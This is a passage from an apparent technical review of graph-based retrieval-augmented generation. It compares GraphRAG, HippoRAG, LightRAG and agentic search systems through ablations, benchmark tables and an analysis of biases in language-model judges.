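*Democratizing GraphRAG* (2026) tests a cheap graph built without a language model. In its tests, graph-only retrieval was also the most vulnerable to missed entities, but starting the graph walk from BM25's results made up for many of the misses.

Cleaning the graph helps too. In *PAGE-RAG* (2026), a system for questions about long documents scored 90.1 when it removed duplicates and noise from its graph, and 86.3 with the raw graph.

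But better extraction does not necessarily close the gap with flat retrieval. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) gave the extraction model hints about entities taken from the test questions, which no real index could have. The best graph method's accuracy rose by 1.7 points to 91.4%, still below flat retrieval's 93.4%. The edges seemed to matter little for these single-hop questions. Replacing a trained component that passes information along the edges with a simple average of the retrieved nodes changed accuracy from 89.7% to 89.5%.

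### One graph, used in two ways

A graph can help by finding new passages or by presenting known facts more clearly. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, separated the two. GPT-4o-mini extracted one set of triples from each collection, and the researchers then compared three systems:

- The baseline gave the reader the three text pieces most similar to the question, each of at most 500 characters.
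- The prompt version added up to eight triples, all from documents that the baseline had already found.
- The retrieval version added no triples. It looked up the question's entities in the graph and fetched up to two more pieces of text from other documents linked to them.

They used 50 bridge questions and 50 comparison questions from HotpotQA, and 50 questions that required facts from two computer science papers. Four models served as readers: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. These are the average accuracies, with the share of questions for which the system found all the needed documents in brackets:

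| | Baseline | Triples in the prompt | Extra passages through the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, bridge | 48.5 (22) | 50.5 (22) | 65.5 (46) |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 92.0 (86) | 91.0 (86) | 93.0 (98) |
| Two papers | 73.0 (50) | 76.5 (50) | 86.0 (72) |

Restating retrieved facts as triples did little. Scores on bridge questions fell by as much as four points or rose by as much as six, depending on the reader, and the readers' answers became less faithful to the retrieved text. Using the same triples to fetch passages improved every reader's scores on both question sets where evidence was missing, by 12 to 22 points on bridge questions and 4 to 28 points on two-paper questions.

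Following the graph one step further found the missing evidence for only one more bridge question. Most of the remaining failures came from the limit of two extra passages and from names that appeared in different forms. Longer walks may still help on MuSiQue, since HotpotQA's questions never need more than two passages.

The experiment lacks an easy control, a flat index returning five pieces of text instead of three. Jonah and colleagues argue that extra length alone can't explain the gain, because the graph also added passages to the comparison questions without helping much. But the readers already answered 92% of those questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. The two-paper questions also favor the graph more than ordinary questions would, because their writers started from entities that the graph had linked to at least two papers, and each question names the entity.

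The samples are also small. With 50 questions, one answer is worth two points. The four readers answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate tests. Other ablations also have small samples. When *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) removed the graph from a system for a scientific facility, the score fell by 6.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 20.7 to a rise of 5.0.

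### Entities without links

Another way to isolate the graph is to keep the extracted entities and drop the links between them. *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* does this with a system called UnWeaver, from Samsung. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the entities in each passage and describes each one.
2. The program merges entities with identical names and joins their descriptions end to end.
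3. It embeds each joined description and compares it with the question.
4. The closest entities "vote" for the passages they came from, and the passages with the most support go to the reader in their original wording.

A long passage can therefore match a question through any of its subjects, as in HippoRAG. But no edge connects Erik Hort to Montebello, so a question about his birthplace can reach the second passage only if the village's description resembles the question or Hort's name appears there.

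The researchers compared UnWeaver with the other systems on three sets of single-hop questions and on MuSiQue. All the systems used the same embedding model and the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how far the factual statements in an answer agree with the reference. Each score is an average over five evaluation runs. In the last row, the language model receives the passages that each dataset marks as correct.

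| | COVID-QA | eManual | Tech-QA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 21.4 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| Flat index | 37.9 | 47.9 | 32.2 | 20.1 |
| UnWeaver | 38.2 | 48.1 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| UnWeaver with PageRank | 37.0 | 45.1 | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| Correct passages supplied | 47.7 | 53.2 | 33.7 | 21.8 |

UnWeaver scored within one point of the flat index on every dataset, and its three small gains are about the size of the variation between runs. Splitting passages into entities without linking them was essentially no better than embedding the passages directly.

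HippoRAG 2 beat both on Tech-QA and MuSiQue and trailed them on the other two. Its 1.9-point lead over the flat index on MuSiQue is more than a quarter of the seven points that perfect passages added over no retrieval. The links may not explain that lead, because HippoRAG 2 also has triples and a filter, and its biggest lead came on Tech-QA, where questions don't require joining passages. On Tech-QA and MuSiQue, it also scored slightly above the reader that received the correct passages, so part of its advantage may come from how answers are scored rather than from better retrieval.

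Replacing the vote with Personalized PageRank lowered UnWeaver's score on all four datasets, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. UnWeaver has no edges between entities, so PageRank can move only through passages that share a name, which adds little to a direct match. PageRank's large effect in HippoRAG therefore depended on the graph's relation and synonym edges.

### Right answers from missing evidence

In all these tests, the reader model can answer correctly from prior knowledge even when the search fails. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues checked directly whether the part of the graph each search returned contained the facts needed for the answer. They used an existing knowledge base of 1,836 entities and 2,839 triples, so extraction errors did not affect the results. They wrote 96 usable questions of the form "How are X and Y related?" and ran each through five search methods, which gave 480 results.

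| Share of the question's entities that the search returned | Results | All answer entities returned | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 70 | 44.3% | 77.1% |
| Half or more, but not all | 165 | 45.5% | 84.2% |
| All | 245 | 98.4% | 91.4% |

The evidence was complete in 98.4% of cases when the search had returned every entity in the question and in only about 45% of the others. Accuracy varied much less, from 77% to 91%. Across the whole test, the reader gave 417 correct answers but had complete evidence only 347 times, so it gave at least 70 correct answers without complete evidence. It may have had part of the evidence for some of these, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any one of the right entities, while the evidence had to include all of them. The questions were also artificial, and the 480 results come from five versions of the same 96 questions.

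The other experiments support the same conclusion. In tests by Jonah and colleagues, the baseline's readers answered 34.6% of bridge questions and 71.4% of comparison questions correctly when a needed document was missing. In Han and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, GraphRAG's local search scored less than two F1 points below flat retrieval, although its text contained the answer for only 42.2% of questions, less than half the share for flat retrieval. Some of GraphRAG's text may have given the answer in different words, but the reader's own knowledge must partly explain why the scores were so close.

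An ablation that scores only answers will therefore understate the importance of every part of a retrieval system. This matters most for private documents, where the reader model has no prior knowledge and a failed search is more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

### Which parts earn their place

The experimental support is strongest for links between passages, provided that the system uses them to find text. On bridge questions, these links lead to evidence that similarity search misses, and following them for one step gets most of the benefit when a question needs two passages. Longer walks clearly help in HippoRAG's own ablations, mostly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but no independent experiment has compared them with a simple one-step lookup on questions that need longer chains of passages.

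Entity extraction is worth doing only to make those links. UnWeaver gained nothing from entities alone, and the triples that Jonah and colleagues added to prompts didn't reliably help models that already had the passages.

The case for summaries is weakest on factual questions, although none of these experiments removes only the summaries from GraphRAG. On HotpotQA, the text from Han and colleagues' global search contained the answer string for 88.6% of questions, the same share as flat retrieval's passages, but global search's F1 score was 15 points lower. A long summary can contain the right name by accident, or mention it without the detail that identifies it as the answer.

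## Whole-corpus questions graded by language models

Community summaries do little for factual questions, but Microsoft designed them for questions about a whole collection, which must be tested differently. A question such as "What are the main themes in these articles?" has no answer key. Two people who had read all 609 news articles in the MultiHop-RAG collection would probably list different themes, and both lists could be good. A human grader would also have to read more than a million tokens before judging an answer.

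Edge and colleagues had language models write the questions and grade the answers. Developers of other graph systems, including LightRAG, adopted similar tests, so weaknesses in the method affect much of the published evidence that graph-based retrieval helps with broad questions.

### Questions written from a description

The researchers gave a language model a short description of each collection and its purpose. The model generated five kinds of user, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, which makes 125 questions per collection. For the news articles, one user was an educator who wanted to teach about health, and one of this user's questions was whether any health articles contradict each other, and if so, why.

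The second collection was about a million tokens of transcripts from *Behind the Tech*, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The news articles came to about 1.7 million tokens. For the podcast, the model generated a question that a technology journalist might ask, about how guests see the effect of privacy laws on innovation.

Because the model wrote the questions from a description of the collection, they don't favor graph systems the way 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions do. However, a question written this way may have no good answer in the collection. If a question asks which health articles contradict each other and none do, the right response is to say so, but a grader who hasn't read the articles can't tell whether that response is correct.

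### How the judge compared answers

Six systems answered every question. Four used GraphRAG's global search, one for each level of community summaries from C0 (broadest) to C3 (most detailed). The fifth was flat retrieval, which filled an 8,000-token window with the passages most similar to the question. The sixth applied the global search procedure to the original passages, with no graph.

For each pair of answers, a model judge received the question, both answers and one criterion. It named a winner or declared a tie, and gave a reason. The criteria were:

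- Comprehensiveness: how fully the answer covers all aspects of the question.
- Diversity: how varied its perspectives and insights are.
- Empowerment: how well it helps the reader understand the topic and make informed judgments.
- Directness: how specifically and clearly it addresses the question.

Directness served as a control. It favors short answers and the first two criteria favor long ones, so Edge and colleagues did not expect any system to win on all four criteria. The judge repeated each comparison five times. A win counted as 100, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0, so a "win rate" of 72% could mean 50% wins, 44% ties and 6% losses.

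| Win rate over flat retrieval (%) | C0 | C1 | C2 | C3 | Source text, no graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, podcast | 72 | 75 | 78 | 79 | 83 |
| Comprehensiveness, news | 72 | 75 | 79 | 79 | 80 |
| Diversity, podcast | 77 | 75 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Diversity, news | 62 | 65 | 71 | 69 | 67 |
| Empowerment, podcast | 43 | 48 | 51 | 49 | 58 |
| Empowerment, news | 43 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 53 |
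| Directness, podcast | 35 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Directness, news | 41 | 45 | 45 | 46 | 46 |

All five systems that covered the whole collection beat flat retrieval on comprehensiveness and diversity, but flat retrieval was more direct in every comparison. Results for empowerment were close to even. According to a model's analysis of the judge's reasons, empowerment depended most on specific examples, quotes and citations, which summaries tend to lose.

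### The same result without a graph

The last column of the table matters most for judging the graph because it shows the system without one. On the podcast, this system had the largest wins over flat retrieval on both comprehensiveness and diversity. In direct comparisons, the more detailed community summaries beat it on comprehensiveness, by 57% to 43% on the podcast (C2) and 64% to 36% on the news (C3). The broadest summaries, C0, did not differ significantly from it. Most of the advantage over flat retrieval therefore seems to come from covering the whole collection instead of an 8,000-token sample.

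The graph's clearer benefit was that the model had less to read for each question:

| Tokens of context per question | Podcast | News |
|---|---|---|
| C0 summaries | 26,657 | 39,770 |
| C1 summaries | 225,756 | 352,641 |
| C2 summaries | 565,720 | 980,898 |
| C3 summaries | 746,100 | 1,140,266 |
| Source text, no graph | 1,014,611 | 1,707,694 |

C0 needed 38 times fewer tokens than the source text on the podcast and 43 times fewer on the news, while beating flat retrieval 72% of the time on comprehensiveness. These token counts leave out building the index, when a model reads every passage. The saving comes from having short summaries, which RAPTOR shows a system can write without an entity graph. None of the six systems summarized text grouped by similarity, as RAPTOR does, so the experiment doesn't show that grouping text by entities produces better summaries.

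### Counting claims

To check the judge, Edge and colleagues used Claimify, a program that has a language model split answers into simple factual claims. For example, a sentence saying that California and New York both introduced incentives for renewable energy contains two claims. Claimify extracted 47,075 claims from the answers.

| Average claims per answer | Podcast | News |
|---|---|---|
| C0 summaries | 32.2 | 34.2 |
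| C1 summaries | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| C2 summaries | 32.5 | 31.6 |
| C3 summaries | 32.3 | 33.1 |
| Source text, no graph | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Flat retrieval | 26.5 | 25.2 |

C0 answers contained 22% more claims than flat retrieval's on the podcast and 35% more on the news. The five systems other than flat retrieval did not differ significantly from one another, so the graph had no significant benefit over summarizing the source text directly by this measure. To measure diversity, the researchers grouped similarly worded claims and counted the groups. On the podcast, every GraphRAG level had significantly more groups than flat retrieval. On the news, only C0 had significantly more at every similarity threshold they used.

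The judge's winner on comprehensiveness matched the winner by claim count in 78% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This figure covers only the one-third of comparisons in which the judge's five verdicts produced a winner; the rest were ties.

A claim count doesn't depend on which answer a model prefers, but it rises with answer length, so it can't rule out that the judge was rewarding longer answers. The researchers also didn't check whether the claims were true.

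### Reversing the order

Han and colleagues tested how much the judge's verdict depends on which answer it reads first. They used existing question sets about meetings and stories, with reference summaries written by people. On ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with the reference, global search scored below flat retrieval on all four sets. On QMSum, which covers meetings, it scored 3.2, compared with 6.3 for flat retrieval. However, ROUGE-2 favors systems that quote the original wording, and global search rewrites it several times.

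They then asked GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 to compare GraphRAG's summaries with those from flat retrieval, showing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the models preferred GraphRAG's summaries on QMSum.

| GraphRAG's win rate (%) | GPT-4o, GraphRAG first | GPT-4o, GraphRAG second | GPT-5.4, GraphRAG first | GPT-5.4, GraphRAG second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search, comprehensiveness | 97 | 12 | 44 | 12 |
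| Local search, diversity | 91 | 82 | 62 | 38 |
| Global search, comprehensiveness | 59 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Global search, diversity | 91 | 91 | 59 | 56 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, local search won 97% of the comparisons on comprehensiveness when its summary came first and 12% when it came second. Testing only one order could have made either system look like the clear winner. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order but still favored the first summary. When it compared local search with flat retrieval on diversity, the first summary won 62% of the time regardless of which system produced it, so its judgments showed no difference between the systems.

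Averaged over the two orders, global search won 29% of comparisons on comprehensiveness on QMSum and 16% on ODSum-story, a set of questions about stories, with GPT-4o as judge. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it won only 3% and 8%. On diversity, it won 91% and 79% with GPT-4o, but 57% and 54% with GPT-5.4. Han and colleagues conclude that flat retrieval is better on comprehensiveness and global search is better on diversity. The conclusion about comprehensiveness is much better supported, because the diversity advantage nearly disappears with GPT-5.4, the stronger judge.

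The comprehensiveness result is the opposite of Microsoft's, probably mainly because the questions differ. Most of Han and colleagues' questions are about a particular person or event, and the relevant details may be in a few passages that flat retrieval can find. A summary of a large community omits many of those details. Both results can therefore be right for their own questions, but GraphRAG's answers are not always more comprehensive.

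### Length, chance and unrelated questions

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested the judging method by running LightRAG twice on the same questions and having language models compare the two sets of answers. A fair judge should have found the sets about equal, but GPT-4o-mini preferred one by 90% to 10%, and four other models made the same kind of error.

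The researchers trace this to three biases. Changing only the order of the answers shifted win rates by more than 30 points. Length also mattered, even when the content was similar. Answers averaged about 200 tokens, and a 25-token difference could produce a gap of more than 50 points in win rate. Adding meaningless words sometimes helped an answer win. Verdicts also varied by chance. After the researchers corrected for order and length, five runs on identical questions gave two wins to a graph system, two to flat retrieval and one tie.

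Their corrected procedure works as follows:

1. Each system writes its answer freely. The system with the shorter answer then writes a new one, aiming for the length of the longer answer.
2. If the lengths still differ by more than ten words after several attempts, a model pads the shorter answer without changing its meaning. The researchers discard the 15% of pairs that still don't match.
3. The judge scores both answers in both orders, twice for each order, and the program averages the scores. Equal totals count as a tie.
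4. The researchers repeat the whole comparison 25 times and report the spread of results as well as the median.

They applied this to three collections of textbooks. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat flat retrieval on 66.7% of questions about the agriculture books, but its corrected win rate was 39.1%, lower than flat retrieval's. GraphRAG still beat flat retrieval on average across the three collections, but by less than eight percentage points. The best system, fast-graphrag, also beat flat retrieval by less than eight points. It ranks what it finds in the graph with PageRank and is a different product from Microsoft's FastGraphRAG indexing method.

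The corrections can also bias the comparison. A thorough answer to a broad question has to be longer than an incomplete one, so forcing both answers to the same length may hide a real advantage. The system with less material also has to pad its answer, which could put that system at a disadvantage instead.

Zeng and colleagues also changed the questions, so the corrections don't account for the whole difference. They objected that the usual method produces questions with little connection to the text. For a Harry Potter novel, it produced one about predicting box office success. Forty volunteers rated how well the book could answer each set of questions, and the average was 2.9 out of 5 for the usual method's questions and 4.4 for the replacements.

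To write the replacement questions, the researchers built a knowledge graph, sampled entities, relations or groups of linked entities from it, and gave these to a model along with the source text. This ties the questions to the text but may favor graph systems. The questions concern parts of the collection, not its overall themes, so the study is a better test of the judging method than of GraphRAG's performance on whole-corpus questions. Zeng and colleagues say Microsoft's questions were based on the beginnings and ends of articles, whereas Edge and colleagues describe starting from invented users and their tasks.

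### Which results survive the corrections

Position bias alone is unlikely to explain Microsoft's original result. If the judge had favored GraphRAG's place in the prompt, GraphRAG should have gained on directness too, but it lost every directness comparison with flat retrieval. Length bias is harder to rule out because it would raise comprehensiveness and lower directness, which is the pattern in the results.

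Even after matching answer lengths and reversing answer order, Zeng and colleagues found that all three graph systems beat flat retrieval on comprehensiveness in the largest collection, the music textbooks, including LightRAG, which lost overall. Flat retrieval did much worse on questions about large groups of entities than on questions about one entity or relation. The graph systems' advantage generally grew with collection size. Like the claim counts, these results suggest that broad questions favor systems that gather material from many places.

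Microsoft later changed its method with *BenchmarkQED*, a set of testing tools announced in June 2025, which alternates the order in which the judge sees the answers. Its published test used 200 questions, divided equally among four types, about 1,397 Associated Press articles on health. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in six trials per question. GraphRAG's global search did relatively better on questions about the whole collection, and flat retrieval on questions about a few passages.

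The test focused on LazyGraphRAG, which writes no summaries in advance. It won all 96 comparisons with other systems that used the same answer model. In a further test, it beat flat retrieval even when flat retrieval had a million-token window, enough for most of the collection, so reading more text is not enough by itself to win these comparisons.

Some caution is still necessary because Microsoft replaced directness with relevance, which removed the criterion that favors short answers and on which a thorough system should lose. LazyGraphRAG also won on narrow questions, such as why junior doctors in South Korea were on strike in February 2024. The answers to such questions can be checked, and the tools can score correctness against a reference answer, but the published comparison reports only the judge's preferences.

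Work by outside researchers gives partial support. *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (2025), which tested systems for teaching, reports that a model judge favored GraphRAG's global search on broad thematic questions and on comprehensiveness. In *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026) compared ways of dividing the graph, using 125 generated questions and a majority vote of five different model judges. Using several judges protects against one model's peculiarities but not against a bias they share, and all five models in the study by Zeng and colleagues shared a bias.

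Hossain and Sarıyüce also point to a source of random variation that repeated judging can't remove. They prove that when most nodes in a graph have few edges, the number of nearly equally good ways to divide it into communities grows exponentially with the graph's size. Edge and colleagues' news graph has about 2.5 edges per node on average, so its summaries may depend heavily on the random seed. Microsoft's original test repeated the judging five times, but always with answers from a single index.

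### A winning answer can be wrong

The judge in these tests receives the question and the two answers without the documents, so it can compare how much the answers cover but cannot check whether they report the collection accurately.

One question asked which public figures the entertainment articles mention repeatedly. Flat retrieval's answer named Taylor Swift, Travis Kelce, Britney Spears and Justin Timberlake. GraphRAG listed people under headings such as actors, musicians and athletes. The judge rated GraphRAG's answer higher on comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment because it covered more parts of the industry. But the question has a factual answer, which can be found by counting names in the articles. If GraphRAG's list included people who appear only once, the longer answer was less accurate, and the judge could not have detected this.

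Edge and colleagues also prompted the model to include relevant general knowledge in its answers. A claim could therefore come from the model's training instead of the documents and still count towards an answer's total. They acknowledge that comparing how often the systems fabricate information would have strengthened their analysis.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), who had both worked on the original GraphRAG paper, examined the accuracy of GraphRAG's answers in *VeriTrail*. They used GraphRAG to answer 20 questions about 1,479 news articles, and people checked 560 claims from the answers against the articles. One automatic checker in the study labelled almost every claim unsupported and was right 24.6% of the time, which implies that about a quarter of the claims lacked full support, excluding claims with inconclusive verdicts.

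Under this strict standard, a claim failed if any part of it went beyond what the articles strongly imply. Some failed claims may have been true, but a reader who wants to know what a collection contains needs claims that its documents support. Metropolitansky and Larson note that each step in which a model writes text is another opportunity for errors, and global search has several such steps.

In Microsoft's news test, C0 answers averaged 34.2 claims and flat retrieval's averaged 25.2. If a quarter of the C0 claims were unsupported, that would be between eight and nine claims per answer, almost the whole lead. Flat retrieval's answers would contain unsupported claims too, so GraphRAG would probably keep some of its lead. This calculation is also rough because the two tests used different articles and questions. None of these studies counted supported claims for both systems on the same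 questions, so they don't show whether GraphRAG's longer answers tell the reader more.

In the factual tests, global search usually gave an answer even when the collection did not contain one. A judge who had not seen the articles might well have preferred many of these answers to a correct refusal because they seemed more comprehensive.

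## Comparisons with agents that search repeatedly

Most of the systems compared so far search once for each question. In agentic search, a language model searches, reads the results and then chooses whether to search again. If agents can join facts from different passages well enough this way, building a graph in advance is unnecessary. But a graph might make each of an agent's searches more productive.

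### Two searches or one graph lookup

IRCoT, described earlier, was an early system of this kind. It searches with each sentence of reasoning it writes. Newer agents may also plan what to find and condense the results before going on.

Take the earlier question about the district where the footballer Alhandra was born. According to Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, a single search with ColBERTv2 ranked the passage about him first and two irrelevant passages next. IRCoT and HippoRAG both found the other passage they needed, about the town of Vila Franca de Xira, but in different ways:

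| | Agent with a flat index | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Embed every passage | Have a language model extract triples from every passage |
| Finding the town | Search for Alhandra's birthplace and read the passage about him | Extract "Alhandra" from the question and start a walk at that node |
| Finding the district | Search for the town's district | Continue the same walk to the town |
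| Model calls for this question | Three | Two |

The agent also has to judge when to stop. The passage about Alhandra gives his birthplace as "Vila Franca de Xira, Lisbon", and the correct answer is "Lisbon", so an agent that stopped after one search would probably answer correctly without checking that Lisbon is the district. On another question, stopping that early would produce a wrong answer. A mistake in an early round can also send every later search in the wrong direction. On path-finding questions, where many leads look equally promising, the agent may never try the right one.

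### HippoRAG as the search tool in 2024

In the HippoRAG developers' 2024 test, IRCoT, which searches repeatedly, gave its best answers when it used HippoRAG for retrieval. The test's recall figures can be used to judge whether repeated search and a graph could replace each other.

| Recall@5 | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, ColBERTv2 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 65.6 |
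| One search, HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| IRCoT with ColBERTv2 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 70.0 |
| IRCoT with HippoRAG | 57.6 | 93.9 | 83.0 | 78.2 |

Searching repeatedly raised average recall by 4.4 points with the flat index and 5.3 with the graph. Switching from the flat index to the graph raised it by 7.3 points for a single search and 8.2 for repeated search. If the two methods were substitutes, each should have helped less when the other was already in use.

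Most of the graph's gain inside IRCoT came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the dataset that suits entity graphs best. The gain was 3.9 points on MuSiQue and 1.0 on HotpotQA. The language model, GPT-3.5, and the flat index were also weak by later standards. NV-Embed-v2 alone later reached 69.7 on MuSiQue with one search, well above every figure in the MuSiQue column.

### A benchmark with unequal collections

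The largest comparison since then is *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, which researchers at New York University published in April 2026. They ran four agents on the full test sets of six datasets. Search-o1 lets the model search whenever it lacks information while reasoning, then condenses the results before adding them to the context. GraphSearch splits the question into sub-questions, searches for each, and checks whether the evidence is enough. Search-R1 and Graph-R1 use models trained to search.

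The researchers paired the agents with a flat index and five other indexes: GraphRAG, RAPTOR, HippoRAG 2, HyperGraphRAG and LinearRAG. The agents used Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Each cell below gives the flat index's score, then the best score among the other five.

| | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
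|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 46.6 / 48.3 | 32.1 / 32.8 | 19.0 / 46.7 | 35.5 / 62.6 | 21.0 / 48.0 |
| Search-o1 | 38.2 / 38.3 | 25.8 / 28.0 | 33.8 / 42.8 | 29.6 / 65.6 | 12.6 / 32.4 |
| GraphSearch | 58.3 / 61.2 | 36.3 / 44.8 | 38.2 / 58.6 | 47.4 / 79.9 | 13.3 / 55.3 |
| Search-R1 / Graph-R1 | 48.7 / 46.7 | 33.1 / 36.2 | 35.8 / 53.4 | 33.6 / 66.3 | 14.4 / 40.8 |

The researchers conclude that agentic search narrows the gap between flat and graph-based retrieval, but that graphs keep a clear advantage on multi-hop questions. The gap narrowed only slightly. Averaged over the three multi-hop sets, it was 27.2 points with one search, fell to 21.6 with Search-o1 and 25.6 with the trained agents, and rose to 31.6 with GraphSearch.

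The gap is hard to interpret because the indexes covered different collections. The flat index held a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which Karpukhin and colleagues had cut into 21 million passages. The graph indexes contained only the passages supplied with the test questions. Agents using the flat index therefore had to find the same facts among far more irrelevant text, which would explain why all three did worse on MuSiQue than a single search.

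RAPTOR's scores give a rough idea of how much the difference in collections matters. RAPTOR has no entities or relations, but the researchers built it from the same small collections as the graphs. With the GraphSearch agent on MuSiQue, RAPTOR scored 55.3 and HippoRAG 2 scored 55.1, so entity links do not explain the 42-point gap in the table. HippoRAG 2 still beat RAPTOR by 8.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18.5 on HotpotQA. These leads may overstate the graph's contribution, because HippoRAG's developers had found RAPTOR weaker than a flat index of the same passages.

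The scoring rule also favors long answers, and GraphSearch produces very long ones. On HotpotQA with the flat index, GraphSearch scored 38.2 to Search-o1's 33.8 on whether the answer contained the reference, but only 6.0 to Search-o1's 39.1 on F1, which penalizes extra words. Search-o1's gain from using a graph on HotpotQA was nine points on the first measure but 2.5 on F1, while its gain on MuSiQue was close to 20 on both.

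### Training a model to search

Search-o1 and GraphSearch rely on prompts to tell the model how to search. Search-R1 and Graph-R1 use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make successful behavior more likely. For each training question, the model makes several complete attempts, each with its own searches and final answer. An attempt earns a reward *r* for a correct answer in the required format. The program then compares each attempt with the others:

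$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{F(r)}$$

*F* is a scaling factor that depends on the rewards in the group. If one of four attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25, so before scaling the successful attempt gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempt, including its search queries, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others, without anyone labeling individual searches as good or bad. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original.

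Search-R1 trains this way with a flat index. Graph-R1 stores facts in a hypergraph, where one edge can join more than two entities. One edge could record that Erik Hort was born in Montebello, New York, on February 16, 1987, which would keep the connection between the village and the state that the triples lost. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* also trained versions of Graph-R1 on the other indexes, and the version using HippoRAG 2's index worked best on HotpotQA, PopQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

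The training set had 5,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the agents could search at most five times. Search-R1 beat Graph-R1 by two points on Natural Questions, but Graph-R1 scored higher on the other five datasets. With the flat index, training added two to four points over Search-o1 on the multi-hop datasets. With the best graph index, it added 10.7 points on HotpotQA, 8.4 on MuSiQue and 0.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

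Training may have helped less with the flat index because the model learns by comparing successful and failed attempts. If the search tool almost never finds the right passage among 21 million, the model has almost no successes to learn from. An agent trained on a flat index of the smaller collection might have improved as much as Graph-R1 did.

The trained agents searched less often. On HotpotQA, Search-o1 made 2.20 searches per question with the flat index, Search-R1 made 1.82 and Graph-R1 with HippoRAG 2 made 1.71. One question was whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion in Istanbul are in the same neighborhood. Search-R1 looked up only the mansion and took the mosque's location from its own knowledge, while Graph-R1 looked up both. Both answered correctly.

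The trained agents depended less on a graph when the model was larger. Graph-R1's average lead across four datasets fell from 14.7 points with three billion parameters to 9.8 with seven billion. For Search-o1, the graph's lead barely changed between seven and 32 billion parameters, falling from 7.8 points to 7.2, and on MuSiQue it grew.

### Structures built for one question

An agent can also plan its searches by drawing up a small graph of the question itself. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Need Pre-built Graphs for RAG*, introduce LogicRAG, which works as follows:

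1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions and marks which ones depend on the answers to others.
2. The program sorts them so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
3. It merges the sub-questions at each stage into one query and retrieves passages for it.
4. The model adds the useful facts to a running summary. If something is missing, it can add sub-questions.
5. After the last stage, the model writes the answer.

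To find which of two films has the older director, the system would search in the first stage for who directed each film and in the second for when each director was born. It could collect these four facts in two searches, and it would discard the plan afterwards.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for all the retrieval systems and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
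|---|---|---|---|
| Flat retrieval, 3 passages | 43.2 | 43.0 | 20.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| LogicRAG | 54.8 | 64.7 | 30.4 |

LogicRAG beat HippoRAG 2 on two of the three datasets without building an index graph. But every system used a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is far weaker than the one HippoRAG 2's developers chose. A weak embedding model can make HippoRAG 2 start its only graph walk in the wrong place, while LogicRAG can search several times for the right passage. The result may therefore reflect how well each system copes with weak search more than the value of graphs.

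LogicRAG also has trouble determining when to stop searching. Chen and colleagues found that a model unsure of an answer kept issuing nearly identical queries, so the program searches only once for each stage. This reduces the number of searches, but a failed search can't be retried. LogicRAG ran fewer rounds of search on average for four-hop questions than for three-hop ones, because the model sometimes answered too soon from partial information.

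Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, combine a plan of this kind with a prebuilt graph. Their planner writes sub-questions with placeholders, such as "Where was #1 born?", and a separate agent answers each one. The index links entities to propositions, which are short sentences that each express one fact, and links those to their source passages. To find out whether the graph or the agent mattered more, the researchers swapped each with an alternative. These are F1 scores on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 3 Flash:

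| | HippoRAG 2's graph of triples | GRASP's graph of propositions |
|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| GRASP's agent | 63.8 | 65.1 |

GRASP's agent beat IRCoT by 3.4 points on one graph and 10.4 on the other, and its own score differed by only 1.3 points between the two graphs. This shows that a good agent depends little on the type of graph. The comparison did not include the same agents with a flat index, so it does not show that a good agent can do without a graph.

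The planner wrote the right number of steps for 89% of two-hop questions but only 67% of four-hop ones. An agent can retry its own search, but once it gives an answer, later agents have to build on it even if it is wrong.

### An agent that did worse with a graph

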